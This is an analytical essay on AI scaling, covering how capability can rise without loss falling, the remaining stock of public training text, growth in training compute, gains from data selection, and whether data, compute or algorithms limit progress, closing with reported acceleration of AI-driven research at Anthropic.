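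A model's ability can change even when its loss hardly does. Suppose a 1,000-token program works only if the model makes the right choice at ten of the tokens, and the model chooses correctly 80% of the time at each one. It succeeds in 0.8^10, or 11%, of attempts. Raising each probability to 95% increases the success rate to 60%. If the other 990 tokens are unaffected, the average loss on a correct program falls by only 0.0017 nats, which is too little to notice on OpenAI's chart.

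Reasoning models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, which takes extra compute when the model is used. Pachocki notes that this doesn't lower a model's perplexity. And a capable model can have a very high loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never writes the letter Z. It would have an infinite loss on any text that contains a Z, but could still be extremely capable.

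Measurements suggest that about half the progress of open reasoning models came without any improvement in loss. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, a November 2026 post, Ivanov compared reasoning models whose parameters are public. Among models with the same base-model perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52% as fast as the leading open models' scores did overall, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. The result was similar whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web text or other training text. Ivanov wasn't sure that the figure applies to closed models, which have much larger budgets for reinforcement learning.

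The timing of OpenAI's progress fits this division. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist observed that the leading score on the index started rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, and that OpenAI's models drove the change. OpenAI's pretraining loss was almost flat at the time. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by about the same factor in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning explains both changes and that Anthropic adopted it later.

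Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the acceleration in AI capabilities coincided with heavier reinforcement learning, more compute at the time of use and the arrival of reasoning models. These changes came within a few months of each other, so their effects are hard to separate. One of the analysis's four measures, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML is a set of machine-learning problems that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't concentrated on in reinforcement learning.

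### How much text is left?

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the usable stock of public text written by people was about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This estimate accounts for the poor quality of some text and for training on the same text several times. If trends continued, developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. In 2022, Epoch AI had predicted that high-quality text would run out before 2026. Between the two estimates, researchers found that carefully filtered web pages were as useful as books and other curated sources, and that training on the same text for a few epochs does little harm.

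The date depends heavily on how developers divide their compute. A run that processes T tokens at r tokens per parameter takes 6T²/r operations, so a developer who trains small models for a long time runs out of text with much less compute. These are the runs that would process 300 trillion tokens:

| Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Training compute (operations) | Years of fivefold growth from Llama 3's budget |
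|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁸ | 4.1 |
| 100 | 3 trillion | 5.4 × 10²⁷ | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 300 billion | 5.4 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 |

Meta released the largest Llama 3 model in mid-2024, so the last column corresponds to dates of 2028, 2027 and early 2026. A developer who trains far past the compute-optimal point could therefore have reached the limit already.

The loss may have little further to fall by the time training reaches the limit. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, for which the refitted Chinchilla equation gives a parameter term of 0.044 nats and a data term of 0.031. Training the same model on 300 trillion tokens would cut the data term to 0.010, lowering the loss by only about 0.02 nats. But the equation was fitted to runs of at most 500 billion tokens, and it assumes that the kind of text stays the same.

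Developers have changed the training text a great deal. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much this helped. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took an openly published training recipe and a public collection of text. They then trained models on combinations of recipes and texts from different years, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 text, or the reverse. They compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy tests, because the training texts differed so much that comparing losses on one fixed text would have been misleading.

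With 10¹⁹ operations, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text helped as much as using 12 times the compute, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one helped as much as using 3.7 times the compute. The two gains were mostly independent, and a model that simply added them explained 88% of the variation in scores. If the compute gains multiply, the combined gain is a factor of 44 over six years, or about 1.9 per year.

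The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens, chosen from Reddit links much as WebText2 was. The 2025 collections draw on scrapes of the whole web, and their makers train classifiers to select the pages that improve a model most. A large part of the gain therefore came from choosing text better, which the variable D in a scaling law doesn't capture. Better selection instead changes the coefficient of the data term.

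Patel and Han give good reasons to doubt that the same ratio holds for the largest models. Llama 3 used nearly four million times as much compute as their largest runs. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits from carefully chosen text, while a large one may do better with everything that is even slightly useful. Strict filtering also leaves less text, which a long run would have to repeat dozens of times. Many improvements to models were mainly meant to make huge runs possible, by keeping training stable or fitting it into memory, and an experiment at 10¹⁹ operations doesn't measure that benefit.

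### How fast is compute growing?

Companies no longer routinely disclose how much compute they use to train their leading models, so most figures are outside estimates. Epoch AI's figure of fivefold growth a year applies to the training runs with the most compute, which haven't always produced the best models. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train and that GPT-4.5 cost slightly less.

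GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, interrupting the trend of rising training compute. Epoch AI attributes this to the economics of post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. Until late 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New methods for reasoning models then let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. For illustration, a developer could cut pretraining spending from $200 million to $20 million while still spending only $2 million on post-training.

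That advantage was temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months, which would take it from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months. After that, tripling post-training compute roughly doubles total training compute. Epoch AI therefore expected in September 2025 that this growth could last little more than another year, and that total training compute would then start to climb again. In *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a 2025 LessWrong discussion, one contributor similarly saw the growth of reinforcement learning as a one-time gain, equivalent to less than a year of ordinary progress.

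The same contributor expected cost to slow the growth of compute later in the decade. Data centres of 1 gigawatt for a single AI company were due in 2026, and the next step was 5 gigawatts. A 5-gigawatt site would need about $140 billion of computing equipment and $60 billion for buildings, cooling and power. Under the refitted Chinchilla equation, a tenfold increase in compute removes only about a third of the reducible loss.

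### Data, compute or algorithms?

The best argument that data is now the bottleneck is that compute can keep growing several-fold a year and the web can't. Patel and Han add that if most of the progress in pretraining has come from better text, progress will stall once developers have found the best selection from a fixed stock, unless synthetic text can extend that stock. They have no evidence that synthetic text is failing and treat the question as open. Repeating and paraphrasing text can also extend the stock, though experiments have given different results for how far.

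The loss curves don't show a data shortage so far. OpenAI's loss fell faster in 2026 than in any earlier period on the chart. If text were the bottleneck, the loss should have leveled off instead. This is only moderate evidence against a data bottleneck, because the measure covers code. Code may be easier to generate and check than prose, so a company could be short of good prose and still improve quickly on this chart.

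Compute is the more likely bottleneck for 2023 to 2025. Leading developers increased pretraining compute only slightly, and the loss barely fell, as scaling laws would predict. This was partly a choice, because post-training improved models more with the same chips. Inadequate techniques may also have held them back. If gw is right that OpenAI tried to scale up and couldn't, the company had enough chips but didn't know how to use them effectively. Algorithms were then the bottleneck, even though the loss curve looks like a shortage of compute.

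Algorithms and compute are hard to separate for another reason, which is that researchers need compute to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&amp;D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes this with an equation from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

Labour includes the work of AI systems as well as people. Doubling labour alone speeds up progress by 46%, while doubling both labour and compute doubles the rate of progress. Ten times the labour with the same compute makes progress only 3.5 times as fast. The equation can describe diminishing returns but not a complete bottleneck, because neither input becomes a hard limit.

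The equation matters for interpreting a November 2026 METR report on Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the report's main finding was that abilities were improving about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI systems doing research. Tadepalli argues that a company has a reason to buy more compute for experiments when its researchers become more productive, and that counting this compute separately reduces AI's share to less than half.

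METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop Anthropic's progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic removed the analysis of particular bottlenecks from the public version, so outsiders can't check whether text, chips or ideas came closest to limiting it. Better base models may not be necessary for a while. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that post-training could turn today's base models into AI researchers better than any human, and those systems could then look for ways around the limits on pretraining.
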